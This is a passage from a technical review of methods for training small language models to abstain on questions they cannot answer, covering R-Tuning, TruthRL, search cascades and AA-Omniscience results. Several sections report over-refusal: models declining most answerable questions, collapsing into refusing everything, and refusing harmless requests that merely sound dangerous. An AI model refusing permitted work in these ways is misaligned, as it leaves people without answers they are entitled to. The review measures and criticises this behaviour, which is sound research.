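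| R-Tuning | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 | 52.6 / 2.4 / 45.0 |
| RLKF (preference training) | 54.9 / 39.9 / 5.2 | 85.1 / 10.7 / 4.2 |
| Ternary reward | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 |
| KARL | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 | 87.2 / 10.5 / 2.3 |

R-Tuning made Llama refuse seven out of eight science questions. Preference training instead more than doubled Llama's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge, and on BioASQ it made Qwen abstain less and give many more wrong answers.

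A quick way to check whether refusals transfer is to compare several question sets. A model that refuses because it lacks the answer should abstain less on sets where it was more accurate before training. Here are Llama's abstention rates, with the question sets in order of its original accuracy:

| Test | Correct before training | R-Tuning | Ternary reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7% | 56.8% | 53.6% | 40.6% |
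| BioASQ | 55.8% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 32.8% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 35.9% | 32.3% | 23.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7% | 87.8% | 18.1% | 9.1% |

With Llama, KARL's abstention rate fell steadily from the test sets with the lowest accuracy to those with the highest, and the ternary reward nearly matched this pattern. R-Tuning made Llama refuse most often on the set it answered most accurately. With Qwen, all three methods produced fewer abstentions on sets with higher accuracy, but R-Tuning produced far too many on every set.

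The change of format probably did more harm than the change of subject. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with R-Tuning on CRAG and tested it on three other sets of factual questions that all ask for a short written answer. The model did abstain more often on the sets where its original accuracy was lower, from 32% of the time on Natural Questions, its best set, to 70% on MuSiQue, its worst.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, R-Tuning cut a model's correct answers from 83.0% to 2.4%, and the model abstained on 91.3%. After TruthRL, the same test gave 84.6% correct answers and 2.7% abstentions. The two models in the study's main experiments have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Refusal explains only part of R-Tuning's drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG's reference answers, with no "I don't know" targets, also reduced correct answers, to 16.3%. The short reference answers probably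 taught the model to skip its reasoning. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on reasoning it had written itself, it still solved 79.5% of the problems. R-Tuning's refusals in mathematics were close to indiscriminate. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lost 0.18 correct answers for each wrong one removed, and withholding answers at random would have lost 0.19.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K stayed roughly the same after training with the ternary reward, with KARL, or on accuracy alone. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the ternary reward cut Llama's correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4% and its wrong answers from 33.6% to 18.5%. KARL reduced both by less, to 62.5% and 26.2%.

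On BioASQ, training on accuracy alone raised correct answers to 66.0% for Llama and 60.7% for Qwen, while KARL left both models with about as many correct answers as before training. Compared with the accuracy-trained models at the same coverage, KARL closed 62% of the gap between random and perfect withholding for Llama and 17% for Qwen. On Natural Questions, it had closed 40% and 42%. Llama's refusals were better targeted in the new subject and Qwen's were worse, so a good result with one small model is weak evidence about another.

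### The claim that refusal is a general skill

These failures are hard to reconcile with the original claim for R-Tuning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and apply to others, and they gave two main kinds of evidence.

The first measure was average precision, which scores how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. After training on five datasets together, models scored higher with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning on HaluEval, which they had not trained on. The researchers also trained models on one dataset and tested them on unfamiliar subjects within it. In these tests, the small models OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-7B each scored higher with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning on one of the two datasets and lower on the other. The clear gains came from a 13-billion-parameter model. Average precision also doesn't measure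 how often a model refuses, so a model can score well and still decline nearly every question.

R-Tuning also made the two smaller models refuse 87% to 99% of questions that nobody can answer, such as how long an invented animal lives, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The version of R-Tuning that replaces answers with "I don't know" scored even higher, at 98% or more, but on unfamiliar MMLU subjects it answered only 13% of questions at 7 billion parameters and 2.4% at 3 billion.

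On ParaRel, a fairer test of transfer, both models kept some ability to choose which questions to answer, though the smaller one lost most of it. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained on 15 kinds of fact and tested on 16 others. OpenLLaMA-3B answered about the same share of questions on the new kinds as on the familiar ones, but its accuracy on those it answered fell from 83% to 44%. Its advantage in correct answers over random withholding fell from 10 points to 2, while LLaMA-7B's fell from 10 points to 7.

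### Prompts that don't mention refusing

In many of these experiments, the prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is unsure. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens without that instruction.

The study used two models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. The short-answer training data combined TriviaQA questions with mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. A modified version of GRPO gave 1 point for a response that matched the reference, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. In the main experiments, one version of this training raised Qwen3-4B's refusals from 53.9% to 96.5% on unanswerable general questions and from 5.5% to 74.2% on unsolvable mathematics problems.

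For the prompt experiment, Wang and colleagues included the "I don't know" instruction in half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero because the model had learned to refuse only when the prompt included the instruction.

A likely reason is that, without the instruction, the model refused too rarely for the reward to have any effect, which is the exploration problem Jha and colleagues had with Granite. The paper describes the experiment only briefly and doesn't identify the model or give its score with the instruction left in. The score of exactly zero may also be partly due to grading, if the checker missed refusals that were worded differently. The result needs repeating, but checking it on any trained model takes little effort.

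Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that an application places before each conversation. That suits a developer who controls the application. Someone who releases a small model for others to run can't rely on the instruction being there, so they should measure coverage and risk with the training instruction, with a reworded version and with no instruction.

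Rewording a prompt can change whether a model's answer is accepted. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families how confident they were in fixed answers to 100 TriviaQA questions, using different prompts with the same meaning. With a confidence cutoff of 0.8, changing the prompt reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer. These models had no abstention training and got more than 90% of the questions right, so the figures may not apply to small models.

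### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for why refusals transfer unevenly. They trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

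The researchers compared each prediction with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. It is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

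Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, confidence read from an added linear layer had a correlation of 0.73. Whether confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the test was to the training data. On new arithmetic topics that closely resembled those in training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics unlike those in training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

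The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence matched consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data. During training, confidence began to match consistency before it could predict accuracy, and it predicted accuracy only on questions close to the training data.

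Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn both to detect how settled their own answer is, which is possible for any question, and to predict how well they will do on particular topics, as an outside observer could from a record of past results. The second ability doesn't help with topics the model hasn't practised. It could explain OpenLLaMA-3B's results on ParaRel, where the model may have learned which of the 15 kinds of fact it was bad at.

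#### Why consistent errors escape

Suppose the question about the Alder Bridge comes with four possible years, and the model gives 94% of its probability to 1878, which is wrong, and 2% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.02 and its consistency is 0.79. If it gave 94% to the correct year instead, its accuracy would be 0.94 but its consistency would still be 0.79, so no cutoff for confidence based on consistency can block the wrong answer and let the right one through.

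This happened on the medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B was badly overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower. Yax and colleagues point out that a model can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a fact, and the two may look the same inside the model.

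Such errors can be common. Meyer and colleagues generated three more answers to each question. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

For a small model, this suggests that refusals should transfer best to facts on which its wrong guesses vary, such as the founding years of obscure towns. They should transfer worst where it tends to repeat one wrong answer, for example when a minor figure shares a name with a famous one. The study didn't test refusals directly, and its adapted models could only predict their accuracy, not answer questions. But a developer can check by asking the model each test question ten times before refusal training, grouping the questions it gets wrong by whether its answers repeat or vary, and reporting the trained model's abstention rate for each group. An overall rate could hide the fact that the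 model declines nearly all the questions with varied errors and almost none of those with repeated ones.

### Later training that rewards only accuracy

A model may pass all these tests and then stop refusing after the next round of training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Every prompt still included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

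After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models' rates fell to 1% or less. Refusals also fell outside mathematics. Three of the models ended up refusing no more than 9% of unanswerable general questions, and the fourth refused 16%. None of the four had been trained to abstain, so their tendency to refuse was fairly weak to begin with. A stronger tendency might last longer, but the reward discourages it in the same way.

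The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table gives refusal rates after training:

| Model | Word problems, accuracy only | Word problems, 10% unsolvable | General questions, accuracy only | General questions, 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
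| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The smallest model barely responded, needing 30% unsolvable problems before its average refusal rate reached about 90%. On solvable problems, the 10% mixture usually lowered accuracy by 5 points or less, though the loss reached 10 points on one small test. Faulty data may explain some of that loss, since a manual check found that about 13% of the supposedly unsolvable problems had been altered incorrectly.

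Training on mathematics made the models refuse far more general questions, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their tests can't establish this, because the general questions were all unanswerable and the answerable ones were nearly all mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse every question outside mathematics would have done just as well.

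### The order of knowledge and safety training

Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as questions it can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared different orders. They used CRaFT, the filtered form of refusal-aware fine-tuning, for missing knowledge. For safety they used FalseReject, which also trains the model not to refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous. The table shows correct, wrong and refused questions on TriviaQA, in percent:

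| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 / 19.8 / 17.2 | 45.3 / 30.3 / 24.5 | 68.2 / 19.6 / 12.2 |
| Knowledge only | 51.6 / 8.7 / 39.7 | 43.8 / 11.0 / 45.2 | 53.3 / 9.2 / 37.5 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 / 12.0 / 30.5 | 44.8 / 11.6 / 43.6 | 67.5 / 8.8 / 23.7 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 / 8.3 / 49.5 | 41.1 / 15.3 / 43.6 | 43.6 / 11.5 / 44.9 |
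| Both mixed together | 37.9 / 14.2 / 47.9 | 40.3 / 18.6 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 16.2 / 41.0 |

Training on knowledge first kept the most correct answers in every model. Mixing the two kinds of data did worst. For Llama and Gemma, it lost more correct answers for each wrong answer removed than withholding answers at random would have.

Knowledge training alone also made the models refuse more requests that had nothing to do with missing facts. Llama refused 59.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 26.4%, and Qwen refused 54.8%, up from 35.3%. Safety training afterwards lowered these rates to 15.2% and 18.2%. When safety training came first, the final rates were 74.8% and 65.8%. The benefit of putting safety training last may come from FalseReject's specific focus on discouraging needless refusals, so a safety dataset without that focus might not help.

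The recommended order, knowledge training and then safety training, also has a drawback. On Natural Questions, knowledge training cut Llama's wrong answers from 42.1% to 21.0%, but safety training then raised them to 34.7%, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

The two kinds of training may interfere because both kinds of refusal rely on some of the same activity inside the model. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of matched prompts. Each set included an unknowable request, such as one for an invented person's phone number, and a dangerous request, such as one for a real private individual's number. Each of these was paired with a similar request that the model should answer. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate dangerous requests from their harmless versions also separated unknowable questions from answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier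 trained on the unknowable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the dangerous requests, where guessing would give 50%. Because the two kinds of refusal overlap, a developer who changes one needs to test both again.

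## Passing refused questions to a search tool or a larger model

When a small model says "I don't know", an application can run a search or ask a larger model. If that second attempt succeeds, a needless refusal takes more time and money but doesn't lose the correct answer. A system that tries a cheap model first and a more expensive one when the first declines is called a cascade.

### What the second attempt costs, and what it can't fix

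The invented small model from earlier answers 240 of 1,000 questions correctly and 160 wrongly and declines 600, so its coverage and risk are both 40%. In this example, 1,000 calls cost $1 with the small model and $10 with a larger one. The larger model would correctly answer 340 of the 400 questions the small model attempted and 360 of the 600 it declined.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Cost |
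|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusals final | 240 | 160 | 600 | $1 |
| Small model, refusals passed on | 600 | 400 | 0 | $7 |
| Untrained small model, 600 questions passed on at random | 540 | 460 | 0 | $7 |
| Larger model only | 700 | 300 | 0 | $10 |

Before training, the small model answered 50 of the 600 declined questions correctly. In the cascade, refusing those 50 costs 50 cents in extra calls, and the larger model can probably answer most of them.

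The 160 questions that the small model answers wrongly never reach the larger model, because the small model doesn't refuse them. Even if the larger model answered every question it received correctly, the system's error rate couldn't fall below the small model's share of wrong answers over all questions. For the same reason, it matters which questions the small model refuses. Passing on 600 questions at random costs the same $7 and gives 60 fewer correct answers.

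*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a cascade isn't always cheaper than calling the larger model directly. It saves money only if the small model's coverage exceeds the ratio of its price to the larger model's, here 10%. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) adds that a cascade incurs the small model's cost on every question, and several times over if it judges confidence by sampling several answers. Ten samples per question would cost $10 per 1,000 questions, as much as calling the larger model.

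The second attempt also changes when the small model should answer. If the larger model is right with probability *q* and calling it costs the equivalent of *k* points, passing the question on earns *q*(1 + *L*) − *L* − *k* on average. The small model should therefore answer when

*p* > *q* − *k*/(1 + *L*).

If the call is free, the penalty *L* doesn't affect the choice, and the question should go to whichever model is more likely to be right. A threshold chosen for final refusals may therefore be wrong for a cascade.

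*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) paired Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 20-billion-parameter model in a cascade for mathematics problems and matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. The cascade chose a model for each problem using a probe that predicted whether the small model would succeed, so the result doesn't show how well the cascade would have worked with trained refusals.

### Cascades of models trained with different penalties

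In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) built a cascade from several versions of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The task was a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out which of five to seven people were knights from their statements. They used the ternary reward with error penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 85% right. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, so about 96% of its attempts were correct. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of its attempts were correct, but around step 80 of training it refused at least 90% of easy puzzles before that rate settled at about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model refused everything.

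The cascade starts with the most cautious usable version, trained with a penalty of 10. When a version abstains, the puzzle goes to the next one, down to the version trained with no penalty. The cascade got 88.1% of puzzles correct and 11.5% wrong, using an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues compared it with majority voting, which asks one model many times and takes the most common response. With 64 queries, voting by the no-penalty model reached 88% correct and 12% wrong. The cascade therefore matched voting with far fewer queries, but it was only about 3 points more accurate than asking the no-penalty model once, and it needs five trained models.

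Asking a single model again worked better. Whenever the version trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, the researchers repeated the question, up to 64 queries in all. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones from about 3% to 7%. Majority voting with the same model reached only 79.5%, but the abstention rate hardly moved, so "I don't know" apparently counted as a vote and often won. The no-penalty model's 88% is a fairer comparison, and repeated queries exceeded that too.

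These gains may not carry over to rare facts. Retrying a puzzle can help because a new attempt may find a line of reasoning that the last one missed, but retrying can't supply a founding year that the model never stored. If a model abstains on such a question 95% of the time, asking it up to 64 times gives a 96% chance that it will eventually guess.

### Training a model to search instead of guessing

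A model that lacks a fact can search for it. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to decide when to search. Their method, MASH, gives a correct answer 1 point, multiplied by a factor that reduces the reward for unnecessary searches. Wrong answers earn nothing. In the strictest version, a response that searches also earns nothing if another response in its GRPO group answered correctly from memory. The model thus learns which questions it can answer from memory without a prepared list of unknown questions.

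The table shows results on Natural Questions, with Wikipedia as the source for searches:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Correct | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward, no search | 26.0% | 0 |
| Accuracy reward, free search | 57.3% | 1.00 |
| MASH, mild penalty | 59.8% | 1.00 |
| MASH, strict penalty | 56.4% | 0.64 |

The mild penalty did not discourage searching at all. Under the strict penalty, the model answered 36% of questions from memory and got 57% of those right. It confidently gave wrong answers from memory to about 16% of all questions, without running a search that could have corrected them.

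Gul and colleagues then removed the search tool and counted every attempt to search as an abstention. The strict version answered 20.9% of questions correctly and 15.5% wrongly. Compared with the model trained for accuracy without search, it lost 9 correct answers for every 100 wrong ones removed, while withholding answers at random would have lost 35. Preference training with labelled unknown questions did about equally well, with 22.3% correct and 17.4% wrong.

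The benefit of a second attempt was clearest on unfamiliar questions. After training on HotpotQA, the MASH model refused too many TriviaQA questions and got 30.5% right from memory, compared with 41.6% for preference training. With search switched on, it got 67.6% right.

When the researchers replaced search with a helper that always returned the correct answer, every training run ended with the model asking for help on every question, which is another form of abstention collapse. Under one of the penalties, asking earned at least half a point each time, while the model could answer only about a quarter of Natural Questions by itself. Gul and colleagues infer that direct training with a ternary reward would fail too, but TruthRL shows that such training doesn't always fail.

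Penalising searches can also make a model search too little. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which uses a 7-billion-parameter model that also reads images, warns that a penalty alone can leave a model "tool-shy" on questions that need a search. *SAAS* (2026) tries to prevent this. It first sorts questions by whether the model needs to search, then penalises every search on questions the model can answer alone, only the excess searches on questions that need some, and no searches where the need is unclear. The penalty applies only when the final answer is fully correct, so it doesn't discourage searching before the model has learned to use the results.

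Supervised training can also trigger searches. In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 3,000 simple questions about facts in a database, a method they call ConfQA. As in other refusal-aware fine-tuning, the target answer for questions the model had got wrong was "I am unsure about the answer". They prompted the model to answer only if confident. In the table below, each pair gives the percentages of all questions answered correctly and wrongly, and the last column gives the median response times on the two tests.

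| System | SimpleQA | CRAG | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 20.0 / 35.9 | 58.7 / 25.7 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| ConfQA, no search | 4.9 / 2.1 | 39.4 / 4.4 | |
| ConfQA, search when unsure | 77.2 / 11.5 | 62.3 / 23.5 | 1.80 / 1.28 |
| Search on every question | 78.1 / 10.5 | 61.1 / 23.8 | 1.90 / 1.90 |

On SimpleQA, ConfQA alone reduced the model's correct answers by three quarters. Using search when the model was unsure recovered almost all of that loss but saved almost no time, because the model was unsure about 93% of the questions. On CRAG, the system was just as accurate as searching every time and a third faster. Most of its remaining errors came from the search stage, since the model was confidently wrong on at most 4.4% of questions.

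This model is large. Huang and colleagues report similar results from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Their system also starts a search at the same time as the model and cancels the search if the model answers, so it reduces waiting time more reliably than it reduces search fees.

### Abstaining after a failed search

Search doesn't always find the answer, and a model rewarded only for correct answers will then guess. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia repeatedly and to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. The reward for abstaining depended on the question, starting from

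1 − *p*^γ,

where *p* is how often an earlier version of the model got that question right (counted as at least 5%) and γ is a setting the researchers call the "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 points on a question with a 5% success rate but only 0.21 on one with a 30% success rate. Answering pays on average once *p* exceeds about 1/4, compared with 1/2 if γ = 1. The reward also falls whenever the model refuses more than expected across a batch, which acts as a brake on collapse.

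The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of searching written by a larger model. They then compared rewards on three sets of questions that require combining facts:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

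With the adjusted reward at γ = 0.2, the model lost 0.15 correct answers for each wrong one removed, while random withholding would have lost 1.27. The fixed reward lost 0.39, so much of the gain doesn't depend on the adjustment. The adjustment mattered most when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning. A fixed reward of just 0.05 then made the model refuse 99.9% of questions, probably because GRPO's normalisation hides how small the reward is. The adjusted reward with γ = 0.2 kept 45.9% of answers correct.

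### Refusal-trained models given documents

A fallback to search works only if the model uses what the search returns, and refusal training can interfere with that. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese factual questions with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, and with one helpful document among nine irrelevant ones. Besides R-Tuning, they tried fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. One version saw only irrelevant documents and learned to refuse whatever it didn't already know. Another saw only helpful documents and always had the correct answer as its target. The table gives correct, wrong and refused questions in percent:

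| Training | No documents | Irrelevant only | One helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 / 57.3 / 2.7 | 10.7 / 53.0 / 36.3 | 86.3 / 13.7 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 32.0 / 49.0 / 19.0 | 8.3 / 20.0 / 71.7 | 79.3 / 13.7 / 7.0 |
| With irrelevant documents | 40.3 / 49.3 / 10.3 | 33.3 / 24.3 / 42.3 | 64.3 / 12.7 / 23.0 |
| With helpful documents | 44.3 / 55.7 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 60.0 / 0.0 | 82.7 / 17.3 / 0.0 |

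When a helpful document was present, R-Tuning lowered the share of correct answers by 7 points without reducing wrong answers. The version trained on irrelevant documents did worse, refusing 23% of questions, apparently because it had learned to rely on its memory and ignore the text. But it handled failed searches best of the four. The version trained on helpful documents never refused, even when every document was irrelevant and 60% of its answers were wrong.

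Irrelevant documents also made the untrained model refuse 36% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues reduced these refusals by measuring the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, then using the difference to decide whether to answer from memory, use the documents or abstain. This lowered the rate from 27% to 18% for the version trained on irrelevant documents.

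Search can also make a model more likely to answer questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%.

TruthRL avoided the worst of these faults when its training prompts included retrieved documents. The next table shows Wei and colleagues' averages over CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions:

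| Training, with documents | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 54.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2 / 47.7 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 44.4 / 18.8 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

With documents, TruthRL's share of correct answers was 13 points higher for Llama and 19 points higher for Qwen than without them, while the share of wrong answers hardly changed. The models used the documents to answer questions they would otherwise have declined, which is what a fallback should let them do.

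TruthRL still lost some correct answers by refusing questions. Compared with the models trained on accuracy alone, it lost 0.27 correct answers for each wrong one removed with Llama and 0.29 with Qwen, versus about 1 when answers are withheld at random. The loss was largest on MuSiQue, where Llama's correct answers fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and its wrong ones from 73.7% to 15.9%. Llama declined to answer 69% of those questions even when given documents, which leaves them for a larger model or a person.

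## Comparing the trained small model with a larger one

A developer who can run only one model may have to choose between a small model trained to abstain and a larger one without that training. The larger model has stored more facts, but it may guess more or less often than the small model when it doesn't know an answer. Abstention training can reduce guessing but can't supply missing facts.

### Missing facts and guesses

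In a hypothetical example, a small model knows the answers to 20% of a set of questions. After abstention training, it refuses 80% of the questions it doesn't know and wrongly refuses 20% of those it does. A large model knows 50% of the answers, gives all of them, and guesses on 59% of the rest. For simplicity, every guess is wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
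| Small, before training | 20% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Small, after training | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |
| Large | 50% | 29.5% | 20.5% | 37% |

Before training, the small model gave wrong answers to 80% of the questions, 50.5 percentage points more than the large model. If it had guessed on only 59% of the questions it didn't know, as the large model does, it would have been wrong on 47.2% of all questions. So 32.8 points of the gap came from guessing more readily, and the other 17.7 came from knowing less.

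The small model made more false statements than the large one before training, but afterwards it makes just over half as many. The large model's lead in correct answers grows from 30 points to 34. The original 30 points were all due to facts the small model lacks, and the other 4 come from the trained model saying "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly.

### The base-rate effect

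The trained small model is much better than the large one at refusing questions it can't answer (80% against 41%), yet its answers are less reliable because it knows less. Out of 1,000 questions, the small model knows 200 and answers 160 of them. It also guesses on 160 of the 800 it doesn't know, so half of its answers are guesses. The large model answers 500 questions correctly and guesses on 295 of the other 500, so about 37% of its answers are guesses.

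If a model knows a share *k* of the answers, gives a share *a* of those, and guesses on a share *g* of the rest, its ratio of wrong answers to right ones is

[(1 − *k*)/*k*] × (*g*/*a*).

The first factor, which depends only on the share of questions the model can answer correctly, is 4 for the small model and 1 for the large one. The small model therefore has to be four times as selective to be equally reliable. To match the large model's risk of 37% while still answering 80% of known questions, it would have to refuse about 88% of unknown ones. A model that could answer only 5% of questions correctly would have to refuse 97.5% of unknown ones.

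The same effect helps on easier questions. If the small model refused in the same way on a subject where it knew 80% of the answers, it would answer 64% of questions correctly and 4% incorrectly, a risk of 6%. A developer therefore needs to know how much of the application's subject matter the model knows.

Counting only false statements makes the small model look better than it is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L*, and a refusal scores 0. Per 100 questions, the small model scores 16 − 16*L* and the large one 50 − 29.5*L*. The small model scores higher once *L* is above about 2.5, but both scores are then negative, so refusing every question would be better. The small model beats refusing everything only when *L* is below 1, and in that range the large model scores higher. The small model may still be the right choice because it is cheaper or runs on a phone.

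### Knowledge and guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, comes close to measuring the two parts separately. Accuracy roughly measures what a model knows. The hallucination rate, which leaves correctly answered questions out of the denominator, is close to the guess rate *g* in the example. The separation isn't perfect, because accuracy leaves out facts that a model knows but declines to give. The invented small model knows 20% of the answers but would have an accuracy of 16%.

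The small models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family have little knowledge and often guess, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) tested a much larger Qwen3.5 model about two weeks earlier. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two and leave out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong, of all questions | Risk |
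|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7% | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 30% | 88% | 62% | 67% |

The largest model's advantage comes entirely from knowing more, since it guesses slightly more readily than the small ones. Newer versions show the same pattern. The 397-billion-parameter model scored 16 points higher (correct minus wrong answers) than its 235-billion-parameter predecessor, mostly because accuracy rose from 22% to 30%. The guess rate fell only from 90% to 88%. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose only from 12.7% to 12.8%, and the guess rate fell from 84% to 80%.

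If Qwen3.5 9B guessed on 35% of the questions it couldn't answer, instead of 82%, and lost no correct answers, its risk would fall to 67%, the same as the 397-billion-parameter model's. That looks achievable. Without documents, TruthRL cut Qwen2.5-7B's guess rate from 79% to 16%, calculated from averages over four question sets, though the model also lost just under a fifth of its correct answers. Wei and colleagues didn't test TruthRL on AA-Omniscience, whose specialist questions may be harder for a model to sort into those it can and can't answer. But a model with a risk of 67% would still be of little use. To get down to 25%, Qwen3.5 9B would have to decline about 94% of the questions it couldn't answer, still without losing any correct answers.

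Small models have caught up much faster in other abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) put Qwen3.5 27B level with a medium-effort version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. On AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to model size and concludes that more reasoning can't close it. That is right for the facts the smaller model lacks, but the score also penalises guessing, and how often a model guesses depends much less on its size.

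#### Large models as a moving standard

The best large models differ far more from each other in guessing than in knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guess rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. These results can't be compared with those for Qwen3.5, because Artificial Analysis released a new version of the benchmark in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy.

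Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark's results page, 68%, and a net score of 46, which means it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, for a guess rate of about 69% and a risk of 24%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its net score and guess rate imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, for a risk of about 7%. Carbon's accuracy may be lower partly because it declines questions that it could have answered.

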